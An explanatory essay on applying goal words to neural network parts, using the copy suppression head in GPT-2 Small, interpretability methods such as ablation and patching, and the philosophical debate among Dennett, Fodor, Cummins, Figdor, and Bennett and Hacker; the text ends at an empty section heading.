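# Homuncular decomposition and intentional descriptions of neural network components

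## Network parts, goals and the words used for them

An intentional description explains what something does using words such as "wants", "believes", "tries" or "decides". Philosophers have applied such words to parts of a mind as well as to whole people, and have explained a mind's abilities as the work of simpler agents inside it. This is called homuncular decomposition, after the Latin for "little man". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the internal computations that produce an artificial neural network's outputs, now write in much the same way and often assign jobs to a network's parts. A part, or component, is any piece of a network that a researcher can single out and intervene on, from one neuron up to a whole circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey,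 lists "duplicate-token detection, subject inhibition, and name moving" among the roles that researchers have found inside a single circuit.

### One sentence, three readings

The sentence "this head is trying to suppress repeated words" fits head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is one of the model's 144 attention heads, units that move information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined this head in *Copy Suppression*. When the text so far is "All's fair in love and", earlier layers raise the score of "love" as the next word. The head then gives a large weight to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

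On the mildest reading, "is trying to suppress" is shorthand for a function and can be replaced by "lowers the score of" without losing any meaning. Technical writing needs such shorthand, and it is usually harmless. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) says that "a destination token has decided how much to attend to a source token", and gives the formula that determines the amount right beside the phrase. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model works on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes finding out "what model components care about", meaning which differences between two texts change a component's output.

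The sentence may also be a prediction. People who try to do something usually keep doing it when circumstances change, so a reader could expect the head to lower repeated words in computer code, nonsense or random tokens. This is partly correct. Earlier researchers had found such heads on narrow tasks and named them after those tasks. They called them "negative name mover heads" where the model had to finish a sentence with the right person's name, and "anti-induction heads" where it had to continue a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues found that head 7 of layer 10 ranks first in GPT-2 Small on measures of both behaviours, and the anti-induction measure uses random tokens. But the prediction is too broad, because the head acts on a repeated word mainly when earlier layers already predict that word. "Repeated words" should read "repeated words that the model is about to output again".

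A speaker may also mean literally that the head has a goal. McDougall and colleagues do not claim this, and they say they do not know why heads of this kind form. They offer three candidate explanations, each of which suggests a different purpose. Training may favour these heads because they curb overconfident predictions, because they correct crude copying by early heads, or because they cancel a side effect of using the same matrix for incoming and outgoing tokens. Some evidence supports the first explanation, since removing the head's direct contribution shifts the model from slight overconfidence to slight underconfidence, but the researchers note that this could be incidental. One can therefore know in detail what a part does without knowing what it is for, let alone whether it wants anything. A similar problem arises in research on whole models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique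 of research on scheming by AI systems, concludes that the results of many such studies do not justify their talk of beliefs, preferences and goals.

### The parts in question

A language model of the transformer type turns each token of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. If z₀ is the starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the two kinds of layer (attention layers, which contain the heads, and multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, which work on each position separately), then the last vector is

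z = z₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L).

After a rescaling step, a final matrix turns z into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because z is a sum, each logit is also a sum if the rescaling is held fixed. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a given head contributed to the logit for "love".

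The heads in a layer run side by side and add their results independently. What one head adds at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W_O W_V xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the stream's vector at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the matrix W_O W_V fixes what information the head carries over. Where the information comes from and what the head does with it are thus separate matters, and one can examine each in the weights. For the head in GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues did both. Given that the head attends to some token, that same token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. And for 95.7% of the vocabulary, if the model is about to predict a token, the head gives its largest weight to that very token among all the candidates. Those two figures, from an idealised setting with one token at a time, say most of what "suppress" says.

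In image networks, and in some networks that play games on a grid, the basic part is a channel. A channel is the map of numbers that a convolutional network produces by sliding a small filter over the grid and computing one number at each position. For instance, a channel that responds to vertical edges has high values wherever the image contains a vertical edge.

In larger models, many neurons, heads and channels do not stand for a single recognisable thing. Researchers therefore often work with features, which are directions in a network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that correspond to a recognisable property such as positive sentiment. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction on the list is a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues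 (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means the thing inside the model (the vehicle of a representation) and sometimes the property outside it (the content). A "deception feature" in the first sense is a direction that becomes active around deception, which does not imply that the direction or the model deceives anyone.

### Intervening on a part

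A correlation between a component's activity and a model's behaviour does not show what the component contributes, so researchers change the component's activity and observe the effect on the output. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zero, its average value, or its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

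The copy-suppression study used ablation to measure how much of the head's effect its description explains. It first replaced the head's direct contribution with its average and measured how far the model's probabilities moved (D₁). It then kept only the part of the head's output that copy suppression accounts for, replaced the rest with its average, and measured the distance again (D₂). The share of the effect explained is 1 − D₂/D₁, which came to 76.9% over a large sample of web text. That is high for a description of one component across such varied text, but it leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

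Activation patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component handles information about the landmark. If the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead, patching would pick out the components that handle information about the language.

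The direction of the swap also matters. Suppose two components must both work for the right answer to appear. Spoiling either one breaks the answer, which shows that each is necessary. But restoring only one when both are spoiled does nothing, so a researcher who tried only that would miss both. Researchers also can't learn from patching how components behave on texts unlike those in the test, which is a problem for anyone who reads "trying" as a prediction about new conditions.

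Researchers steer a model by adding to its activations, or overwriting them, to change its behaviour in a chosen way without retraining it. For example, they might strengthen the activation direction for positive sentiment and see whether the text becomes cheerful.

Any of these interventions can yield two different measures of how much a part matters. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the direct effect of changing a component from the total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their original values. The total effect is the change in the output when later components can change in response. Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that three contributions make up the logit for "Rome". They come from an early head A, a later head B and a still later layer C, whose contribution opposes the other two.

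| Contribution | Nothing removed | A removed, B and C held fixed | A removed, B and C free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Logit for "Rome" | 7 | −3 | 4 |

The direct effect of removing A is −10 and the total effect is −3. Head B now contributes more and layer C subtracts less, which restores 7 of the 10 lost points. This proportion is realistic. McGrath and colleagues found that, for the middle layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and people are understandably tempted to describe it in terms of purpose. When someone reports that "removing the head hardly mattered", they have measured the total effect, and the head's direct effect may still have been large.

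### Three ways to predict a machine

Discussions of when goal words are appropriate usually start with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how one might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one traces its physical states by the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one assumes that each functional part performs its task and follows the program. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine has certain information and the goal of winning, and works out the most rational move. He thought that only the intentional stance was manageable against the best programs, even at that time. The intentional stance is much less necessary for a thermostat. One can say that it shuts off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, but Dennett (1981),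 in *True Believers*, calls this a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people who do not know the mechanism. The stance is even less useful for a lectern, because crediting it with a desire to stay where it is only predicts what everybody already knew, that it would not move.

On this view, people are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. There is more dispute about what that success proves, and Dennett's own wording changed. In 1971 he said only that one can predict such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and left aside whether they really have them. By 1981 he held that there is nothing more to being a believer than being reliably predictable in this way. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a slightly more careful claim about whole AI systems, that the usefulness of treating them as agents is good evidence that they are agents.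 Anyone who accepts the 1981 position will see little difference between the second and third readings of the sentence about the head, because on that position the goal would be real enough if describing it reliably predicted what the head does, and did so better than rival descriptions.

Dennett argues that an observer who could predict everything from the physics, and so never needed to mention goals, would still miss real patterns. A stockbroker can order the same shares with many different movements of finger and voice, and only a description of what he wants groups them together. This argument works well for stockbrokers but less well for a single attention head, because a researcher who can inspect every weight is close to being such an observer, and the head has few ways of doing whatever it does. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by Bennett, gives the contrasting example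 of an animal that seeks food in many ways in response to many different cues. A physiological account would probably not show what these have in common.

Predicting a system's behaviour from its goals also requires some confidence about either its goals or its beliefs. We can more or less take a dog's drives for granted and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that with language models both the drives and the beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. A part of a model is no easier to interpret, because its "behaviour" is a vector that other parts use.

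### The order of the checks

A claim about a network part can go wrong at several points, and an early failure may make the later questions pointless. The order below is only for convenience, as the field has no agreed procedure.

1. Does the verb make sense for a part at all, or only for a whole agent?
2. Is there a separable part for the verb to describe, or does its boundary exist only in the researcher's diagram?
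3. Does a goal description predict anything that a mechanical description of the same part does not, and does the part drive behaviour or merely supply information to others that do?
4. If the network recovers from damage to the part, or if training has favoured the part, is that evidence of a purpose?
5. If some parts do have something like drives, what follows for the goals of the whole?

A writer can drop an intentional verb, keep it as shorthand, preferably with the mechanical paraphrase close by, or keep it as a tested hypothesis. The third option requires saying what result would have refuted the hypothesis and having looked for that result. None of these choices implies that the part literally has a goal, although a follower of the later Dennett could take the third that way. On the evidence so far, the second option fits the head in GPT-2 Small, because "suppresses" is fair shorthand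 for two measured properties of its weights, while "is trying to" adds nothing that anyone has tested.

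## Explaining an able system by less able parts

The main objection to explaining a mind by smaller agents inside it is the old one that this leads to an infinite regress. Suppose someone explains sight by saying that the eyes send a picture to the brain, where a little man looks at it. The little man must then be able to see. If the same explanation accounts for his sight, there is a second man inside his head, and so on without end. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, adds that an infinite series of viewers might need infinite time or energy to perceive anything.

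### Stopping the regress

The usual reply to the regress objection is to keep the homunculus but give it less to do. In passages that Nizami quotes, the psychologist Fred Attneave argued around 1960 that a regress follows "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". If other parts of the brain do some of the work, the homunculus needs fewer abilities than the person does. It could contain a smaller homunculus, as long as each one has some functions that the next one lacks.

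In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), the philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated the idea with a little man in the head who keeps a library. When a person decides to tie a shoelace, the little man fetches the volume on tying shoes, reads the first instruction and presses a button that makes the left hand take hold of one end of the lace. Grasping a lace is itself complicated, so Fodor added a foreman who supervises it, with workers under him who look for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers. He meant the scheme seriously. The instructions explain how the person ties the shoe, and the little man stands in for mechanisms that psychologists can't yet specify. Fodor points out that giving him a job makes it plain that an account of the mechanism is still missing. A researcher who writes that an attention head "detects" duplicate words, without knowing how, is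 likewise using the verb as a placeholder for an unknown mechanism.

Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) gave this kind of explanation a general form. To explain a capacity C of a system, one finds other capacities c₁, …, cₙ of the system or its components, and a program, which is an organisation that one could draw as a flow chart. The explanation succeeds if exercising c₁, …, cₙ according to the program amounts to exercising C. For instance, an assembly line can make a car because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. General laws of nature can then explain the capacities that the analysis doesn't break down further.

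On this account, a part's function is whatever the analysis relies on it to do. The function depends on which capacity of the whole is being explained, so a worker's skill may matter for one product but not another. A part can also have a function without being designed or beneficial. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, biologists would still say that a function of their wings is to enable flight. McDougall and colleagues could therefore describe what the attention head they studied contributes to GPT-2 Small's predictions without knowing why training had produced it.

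The best-known statement of the approach is in Dennett's book *Brainstorms* (1978), which he quotes in *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer wants to build a computer that understands questions in English. The programmer first divides the machine into evaluators, rememberers, overseers and the like, each with a job that calls for intelligence. The programmer then divides each of these homunculi into less clever ones, until the only jobs left are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. At that point the homunculi are "discharged", because no intentional words are needed to describe what the smallest parts do. The philosopher William Lycan called this strategy homuncular functionalism.

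Nizami thinks that homuncular decomposition fails. He argues that if an outer homunculus controls two functions but an inner one really controls one of them, the outer one controls only the other. The same reasoning applies at every level, so there is no single controller. He also objects that neurons do not sit inside other neurons, so homunculi made of neurons cannot sit inside one another. But a homuncular functionalist can welcome the first conclusion, since the aim was to explain control without anyone in charge. The second objection treats a division of labour as physical containment. Nizami points out that one can draw an army division as boxes within boxes although its platoons stand side by side on the parade ground. He complains that Attneave and Dennett substitute this sort of organisation for true nesting, but it is the only sort that Cummins's flow charts require. His more basic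 objection, that nobody can reduce intentional processes to unintentional ones, is easier to judge by looking at an actual program.

### A program that answers questions

*Baseball* (Green, Wolf and colleagues, 1961) describes a program that does roughly what Dennett's imaginary programmer wanted. The program read questions in ordinary English from punched cards, such as "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?", and answered them using one year of stored American League baseball results.

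The program first turns the question into a list of words, looks each one up in a dictionary and copies its entry. The entry for "Red Sox" is simply Team = Red Sox. Words such as "the", "did" and "play" have no meaning in the dictionary at all. A second routine uses parts of speech to group the words into phrases, working from the end of the question to the beginning. A third combines the phrases and the dictionary entries into a specification list:

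Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7.

Green and colleagues treat this list as the meaning of the question. The processor then compares it with the stored games. Their sample record is a game in Boston on July 7, in which the Red Sox scored 5 and the Yankees 3. The team, month and day match the list, and the question mark matches any place, so the program prints Boston.

The table gives the intentional words that one could naturally use along the way, with what replaces them.

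| Intentional description | Where it applies | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the question | The language routines together | They turn a list of words into a specification list |
| Knows what "Red Sox" means | Dictionary | The program copies a stored entry |
| Decides whether "score" is a noun or a verb | Phrase routine | It is a verb if the question has no other main verb, and otherwise a noun |
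| Decides whether "Boston" is a city or a team | Subroutine in the dictionary entry | The subroutine selects one of two entries according to context |
| Looks for the right game | Processor | It compares the specification list with each record in turn |
| Recognises the right game | Search routine | Each value is the same as the wanted one, or the list accepts any value |

By the last row, the only task left for a little man is to check whether two symbols are the same. The row about "Boston" is less satisfactory, because Green and colleagues give the rule for "score" but say only that a subroutine chooses the meaning of "Boston" that suits the context. The program must contain a definite rule for this, or it would not run, but in their description the subroutine is still one of Fodor's stand-ins.

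Harder questions show why the order of the steps matters. To answer "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", the program first finds every day in July and lists the teams that played on it. It then counts the teams for each day, searches its own results for days with a count of eight, and counts those days. A person who answered the same question would seem to be reasoning in stages, but the program answers it with two searches and two counts in a fixed order.

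The mechanical description also shows the limits of the intentional one. The program could not answer "Did the Red Sox ever win six games in a row?" because Green and colleagues had excluded questions about sequences, along with words such as "most", "highest", "and" and "not". A reader told only that the program "understands questions about baseball" would not expect these gaps, because a person who understood the other questions would normally understand these too. The gaps are unsurprising once the reader knows that the program works by filling in lists of attributes and values.

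### How a decomposition fails

Suppose the designers had drawn an empty box labelled "work out what the question means", with the words going in and the specification list coming out. The box would need nearly all the ability of the whole program, so most of what needed explaining would remain unexplained. Lycan warned against homunculi that merely repeat the ability being explained, and wanted a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented".

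Other explanations fail because they only rename what they are supposed to explain. In a play by Molière, a doctor says that a sleeping potion works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to make people sleep. Saying that a program answers questions with its question-answering module is no better. The same thing can easily happen with networks, because a label on a diagram looks like a finding. If "refusal circuit" means only "the components that make a difference to whether the model refuses", the phrase records an experimental result, which may be valuable, but doesn't explain how the model comes to refuse.

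In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the philosopher Figdor sums up the rule against such failures in three conditions. The parts' capacities must differ from the capacity of the whole, they must be simpler, and the analysis must continue until no part has a cognitive capacity. The head in GPT-2 Small meets all three. The word "suppresses" describes only multiplication and addition, apart from the step that scales the attention weights.

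Every artificial neural network satisfies the last condition if one goes down far enough, because all of it is arithmetic. The difficulty lies in the levels between the arithmetic and the behaviour. Baseball's programmers wrote its routines as separate units and could name each one for what it did. Nobody wrote the intermediate parts of a trained network, so researchers have to find out whether it has any that match the names they give.

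Lycan's version, in *Consciousness* (1987), divides nature into many levels. He held that the distinction between a role, such as remembering, and its realiser, whatever fills that role, is relative to the level one starts from, though philosophers often speak as if there were one line between the two. In Baseball, matching lists is how the program searches for a game, so it realises that search. But matching lists is also a role, which more basic operations of the programming language fill, and the machine's circuits fill the roles of those operations in turn. On this view, there is no single level at which the mental stops and the mechanical begins. Unlike Cummins, Lycan also tied a part's function to its biological purpose, which makes his version harder to apply to an artificial network.

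### Dennett's second thoughts

Dennett changed his mind about the committee more than once. In the Big Think interview *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, he recalls that his first book dismissed the idea of replacing the little man with a committee because it seemed only to make matters worse. By 1978 he had adopted the idea. In a later text, Edge's *Intuition Pumps*, he repeats a remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that the job descriptions in such models leave no room for fooling around.

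In 2008 Dennett still thought the approach "basically right" but regretted the words "committee" and "machine". "Committee" suggested an orderly bureaucracy with clear lines of reporting, which suits a conventional computer. Such a computer has a steady, ample power supply and a scheduler that shares out processing time, so its circuits don't have to compete for either. He now believed that neurons do compete for energy and raw materials, and that those that connect well with others and gain influence do better. He concluded that he had stopped dividing the homunculi at least one step too early. He did not mean that neurons are conscious, and wrote that if they were, athlete's foot would be too. Nor did he think they resemble cancer cells, since they still cooperate within the brain as a whole.

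In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, a 2013 conversation, Dennett used the brain's flexibility to support this picture. When the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sewed a monkey's fingers together, the areas of cortex that had represented two separate fingers shrank and left room for other uses. They soon returned to roughly their old size after he removed the stitches. In experiments by Alvaro Pascual-Leone, people wore blindfolds for eight weeks and their visual cortex began to adapt to Braille and touch. Dennett said neurons gain from taking on new work because a neuron without work stops receiving neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, then loses its receptors for them and eventually dies.

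In *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, a forum discussion of this passage, one participant objects that simple load balancing could explain the same facts. The branches of a red-black tree, a structure programmers use to store data, seem to even themselves out on purpose when one grows much longer than its neighbour, but the procedure only enforces local rules that have no obvious connection with branch length. Another participant replies that bacteria choose the better of two nutrients and that neurons are far more complicated than bacteria. That is a fair reason not to rule out goals in neurons, but the experiments can't establish such goals if a mechanism without them would produce the same reorganisation, and Dennett did not rule one out. He also conjectured that a genetic mutation had made some brain cells go wild again, like escaped farm animals, and the North Coast Journal rightly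 remarks that nobody can yet tell whether this is true.

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett moved the bottom of the hierarchy from neurons to the proteins and other small structures inside them. These structures became the mindless machines, and he described neurons as more enterprising than the obedient clerks he had once imagined. Gessell and De Brigard argue in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (2018) that this change causes more trouble than he recognised. The original plan started with a person, described from the intentional stance, and worked down to neurons, for which the design stance was enough. If neurons also need the intentional stance, their descriptions still use goal words at the level where the plan was supposed to have eliminated them.

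Gessell and De Brigard argue that the two hierarchies may not fit together at all, which would be a deeper problem than Dennett misjudging where the bottom was. A psychologist working down from a person's memory expects to find parts that encode information and parts that retrieve it. A neuroscientist working up from neurons that have their own concerns might find a group whose job is to predict some property P. P may not appear anywhere in the psychologist's analysis of memory. Researchers who measure activity in that group would then not know which of the two functions they were measuring.

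This possible mismatch is a serious problem whether or not neurons are selfish. A researcher who divides a language model's task into sensible steps may find that none of its components performs any of those steps. The claim that explaining neurons requires the intentional stance is less secure. Gessell and De Brigard support it with evidence that neurons are more than on-off switches: they communicate through direct links as well as synapses, release chemicals that affect whole circuits, and seem able to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. This evidence shows that neurons are complicated, but it doesn't show that ascribing wants to them predicts their behavior better than a detailed mechanical account does.

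The revision also applies poorly to a trained network in use. What mattered to Dennett about conventional computers was that their parts do not have to compete for the resources they need to run, and the same is true of such a network. GPT-2 Small runs every head on every text, however little a given head contributes. This does not settle whether heads compete during training.

### Do the parts have to be less able?

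The accounts so far all accept that the parts must be less intelligent than the whole. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, asks why. Other sciences have no such rule. The planets revolve partly because they consist of atoms whose components revolve too, and an animal may digest its food partly because it carries a parasite that can digest. If surgeons opened someone's head and found intelligent little men connected to the eyes and limbs, the little men would explain very well how the person avoids walking into walls. Such an explanation is false because the little men don't exist, but it isn't empty.

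Sober's solution is to distinguish explaining a particular event from explaining a kind of process. An intelligent little man could correctly explain why I now see this page, but he could not explain what seeing is, because he sees too. Only the second kind of explanation requires the parts to be less able than the whole system.

Baseball illustrates the difference between explaining an output and explaining the ability to produce it. Suppose a clerk hidden in the cabinet read the punched cards and looked up the games himself. "The clerk understood the question" would correctly explain why the machine printed "Boston", and it would be important to know, but it would not explain how anyone or anything understands a question. The program's actual routines explain both the printed answer and, for a narrow range of questions, the ability to produce it. Likewise, if a network refused a request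 because one of its parts had assessed the request as harmful, this would be worth learning even if the part's ability to assess harm remained unexplained. A report of the finding should just not present it as an explanation of that ability.

Figdor goes further and denies that it is a fallacy to attribute the same capacity to a part and the whole. A machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Psychologists also ignore the supposed rule against this. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a model of learning in which a system improves its predictions, and they suggested that it might apply to groups of neurons as well as to whole animals. Twenty years later other researchers used the model in a simulation of actual neural activity. Homuncular functionalists could say that only the animal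 really predicts and that its parts do something lesser, but Figdor thinks this makes their theory impossible to refute, because they could say the same about any ability scientists found in a part.

Baseball contains this sort of repetition. To answer how many days had eight teams playing, it must first answer which teams played on each day, so part of answering one question is answering another. Green and colleagues themselves describe the first search as answering an implicit question. The repetition does no harm, so Figdor is right that a part's capacity need not differ in kind from that of the whole. But it is harmless here because the inner question is easier and because the search routine specifies how the program answers it. If the program had handled every question by passing an equally hard one to another copy of itself, it would never have produced an answer. The example therefore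 counts against the first of the three conditions but not against the other two.

Figdor also calls modern homunculi idle posits, meaning that explanations can do without them. Once every row of the table has its mechanical entry, one could delete the intentional column and still predict each answer. But the label on the "Boston" subroutine is useful as long as its rule is missing, because it describes what the rule has to achieve. Most explanations of network parts are at that stage. Despite the word "fallacy", the two sides agree that an explanation is incomplete until someone shows how the part does what it does. Figdor denies only that completing it must remove the psychological word.

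To keep such words under control, she relies on mathematical models of behaviour. Physicists can say that planets, ballerinas and atomic nuclei all rotate because the same equations tell them what counts as rotating. For simple choices, psychologists have the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up in small steps:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v·Δt + noise.

Here x is the evidence so far and v is the average rate at which it accumulates, which is higher when the evidence is clearer. The subject decides when x reaches one of two thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart produces slower choices with fewer mistakes, as happens when experimenters ask people to be accurate instead of quick. Researchers have since used the model to study decisions in fruit flies, and they had to test whether it fit by experiment.

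By this standard, both uses of "decides" in the table are only shorthand. The phrase routine checks once whether the question has another main verb, without gathering evidence over time. The token that Elhage and colleagues say "has decided" how much to attend to another does not gather evidence over time either, since a formula produces each attention weight in a single pass. Other models of decision-making might fit these cases better, and Figdor does not expect one model to cover everything people call deciding. She also warns that nothing intrinsic to an artificial neural network determines whether it represents a psychological process. Someone who claims that a component literally decides would need to name a model of deciding and show that the component's responses fit it.

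## Whether psychological verbs can apply to a part at all

Figdor's proposal to test whether a component fits a model of deciding assumes that "this component decides" could be true. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker deny this for the brain and its parts. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003, revised 2022), they argue that "the brain believes" makes no sense, so no experiment could show it to be true or false. They call the mistake of ascribing to a part an attribute that can intelligibly belong only to the whole the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

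### The argument from behaviour

The reasoning, as Bennett and Hacker (2006) restate it in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, runs roughly as follows.

1. A statement must make sense before it can be true or false.
2. It makes sense to ascribe a psychological attribute to something only if it makes sense to describe that thing as behaving in a way that shows the attribute.
3. The behaviour that shows belief, desire or sight is the behaviour of a whole animal, which moves closer to see better, leaps away from a predator or answers a question.
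4. Neither a brain nor any part of one behaves in these ways.
5. So it makes no sense to say that a brain, or a part of one, believes, wants or sees.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. People learn the word "pain" by learning what behaviour, in what circumstances, entitles them to say that someone is in pain. Bennett and Hacker call such behaviour a criterion and hold that it is part of the word's meaning, whereas a brain scan is only evidence that researchers have found to correlate with pain. People can hide or fake pain, so a criterion is not a guarantee, but the word can apply only to the kind of thing that could show pain. For example, a chair can't hide its thoughts, because nothing it did would count as showing them.

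The argument doesn't depend on minds being non-mechanical. Bennett and Hacker point out that a bracket clock keeps time but its fusée, a cone-shaped pulley that evens out the pull of the mainspring, does not, even though timekeeping is mechanical. They also accept that some psychological verbs apply to parts, because a leg can hurt and a head can itch. Figdor's examples of the camshaft and the piano string therefore don't refute Bennett and Hacker, who never claimed that parts and wholes can't share predicates. But their concession also means that a critic can't reject a psychological description just because it is applied to a part, and has to look at the criteria for the particular verb.

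Strictly, a fallacy is a bad inference. Bennett and Hacker admit that applying a psychological verb to a part is not in itself a fallacy, but they think it leads to bad inferences. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes one that the philosopher Anthony Kenny had already warned against, which is to conclude that because a person does something, the same may be said of the person's brain.

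Bennett and Hacker believe that the mistake harms research. Some patients have had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. In experiments, such a patient's left hand may respond to a picture that only the right hemisphere received, and the patient then gives a mistaken reason for the movement. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that the left hemisphere does not know what the right one saw and has to make up an interpretation. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut fibres and the division of functions between the hemispheres explain as much as anyone can yet explain, and that talk of knowledge hides how much remains unexplained. We can state the useful part of Sperry and Gazzaniga's explanation without "know" by saying that signals about the picture do not reach the areas that produce speech. But that statement helps predict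 which pictures the patient can name, and "does not know" was a quick way of making it.

### Belief in smaller amounts

Dennett and the philosopher John Searle both replied to the book, and the four published their exchange as *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). Dennett agrees that attributing full belief to a part of the brain would be a fallacy. He argues, in extracts reproduced in Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?*, that scientists ascribe only an attenuated belief to parts, without everyday connotations such as responsibility and comprehension. He calls this "hemi, semi, demi, proto, quasi, pseudo intentionality" and thinks it makes explanation possible, because homuncular decomposition depends on it.

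Dennett's main target is the fourth premise. He holds that, as a matter of empirical fact, parts of brains do things strikingly like guessing and deciding. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, observes that even Wittgenstein, whom Bennett and Hacker follow, allowed psychological words to apply to whatever behaves like a living human being. If parts behave enough like people, the words can apply to them too. Dennett does not defend every such description. He thinks that some researchers on mental imagery read too much into their models, and that talk of maps or images in the brain must be introduced carefully.

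Bennett and Hacker accept that belief can come in attenuated forms, but only where some of the usual behaviour is present. A little girl who says that her father is a doctor, and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is, meets some of the criteria for believing it but not others. She can also show a belief without words, by toddling to the sofa to look for the cat that ran under it. A piece of prefrontal cortex does none of this, so they think it cannot have even an attenuated belief. They joke that brains "sort of believe" only in the way that they are "sort of oceans", since brains and oceans both have waves. They also ask whether a part that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

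The joke is fair against anyone who says "sort of believes" without saying how, but it is less effective against a researcher who can specify the resemblance. For example, the head in GPT-2 Small resembles someone holding back a word, because it lowers the probability of the word the model is about to output.

Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, sees a more serious challenge in the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied a sharp line between questions of meaning and questions of fact. If Quine was right, discoveries can change what it makes sense to say. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and physicists kept the word after splitting atoms. Bennett and Hacker could answer that the physicists changed the concept. They say that neuroscientists may introduce new concepts too, and object only to misusing old ones.

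This concession makes the dispute much smaller in practice. Balderas Rosas lists four ways in which Bennett and Hacker let a researcher escape the charge. The researcher can use the word in a derivative sense, extend its regular use through analogy or otherwise, use a mere homonym, or speak figuratively. A researcher who does any of these must give up the conclusions that only the ordinary meaning supports. Suppose someone defines "the head wants to avoid repetition" as "the head lowers the scores of words that are about to repeat", and then concludes that without the head the model would look for another way to avoid repetition. People who want something do look for another way to get it, but the definition doesn't imply that the model would. A reader can catch this mistake by replacing the verb with its definition and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

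In a passage reprinted in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), Dennett compares describing a brain structure in intentional terms to adding a comment to a few lines of computer code. A good comment explains what the lines are for, but it does not translate them, and the machine runs the same without it.

### Is a brain part of a person?

Searle disagrees with both sides. According to Humphries, Searle holds that conscious states exist in the brain as higher-level features caused by its processes, and that thinking happens in the brain as digestion happens in the stomach. He accuses Bennett and Hacker of confusing the criteria for using a word with the state the word describes. Humphries rightly rejects this accusation, because Bennett and Hacker say explicitly that pain behaviour is not pain. They reply to the digestion comparison that one can open a stomach and see food being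 digested, whereas opening a skull shows only what goes on in the brain while the person thinks.

Searle's view doesn't support the claim that an attention head wants things. He locates consciousness in the brain as a working system, and Balderas Rosas notes that Searle argues against Dennett's strategy of dividing a mind into homunculi.

Searle also objects to the word "mereological", because a brain is part of a person's body and perhaps not part of the person. Bennett and Hacker reply that Jack's brain is as much a part of Jack as his legs are. They think calling a brain part of a person sounds odd only because "person" marks a moral and legal status. They compared this in 2006 to London, which was part of the United Kingdom but was not itself a member of the European Union, although the United Kingdom was.

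Harré (2012), in *Behind the Mereological Fallacy*, shares Searle's doubt but thinks that brains don't literally think or imagine. He proposes classifying parts of the body by the roles they play in human activities, including their roles as tools, so that one can call the hippocampus an organ for remembering. On this wording, it is still the person who remembers. Similar wording would suit network components, since "a head for reducing repetition" describes the head's job without ascribing an aim to it. Bennett and Hacker would be stricter, since they deny that people think with their brains in the way they see with their eyes.

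### Two kinds of explanation

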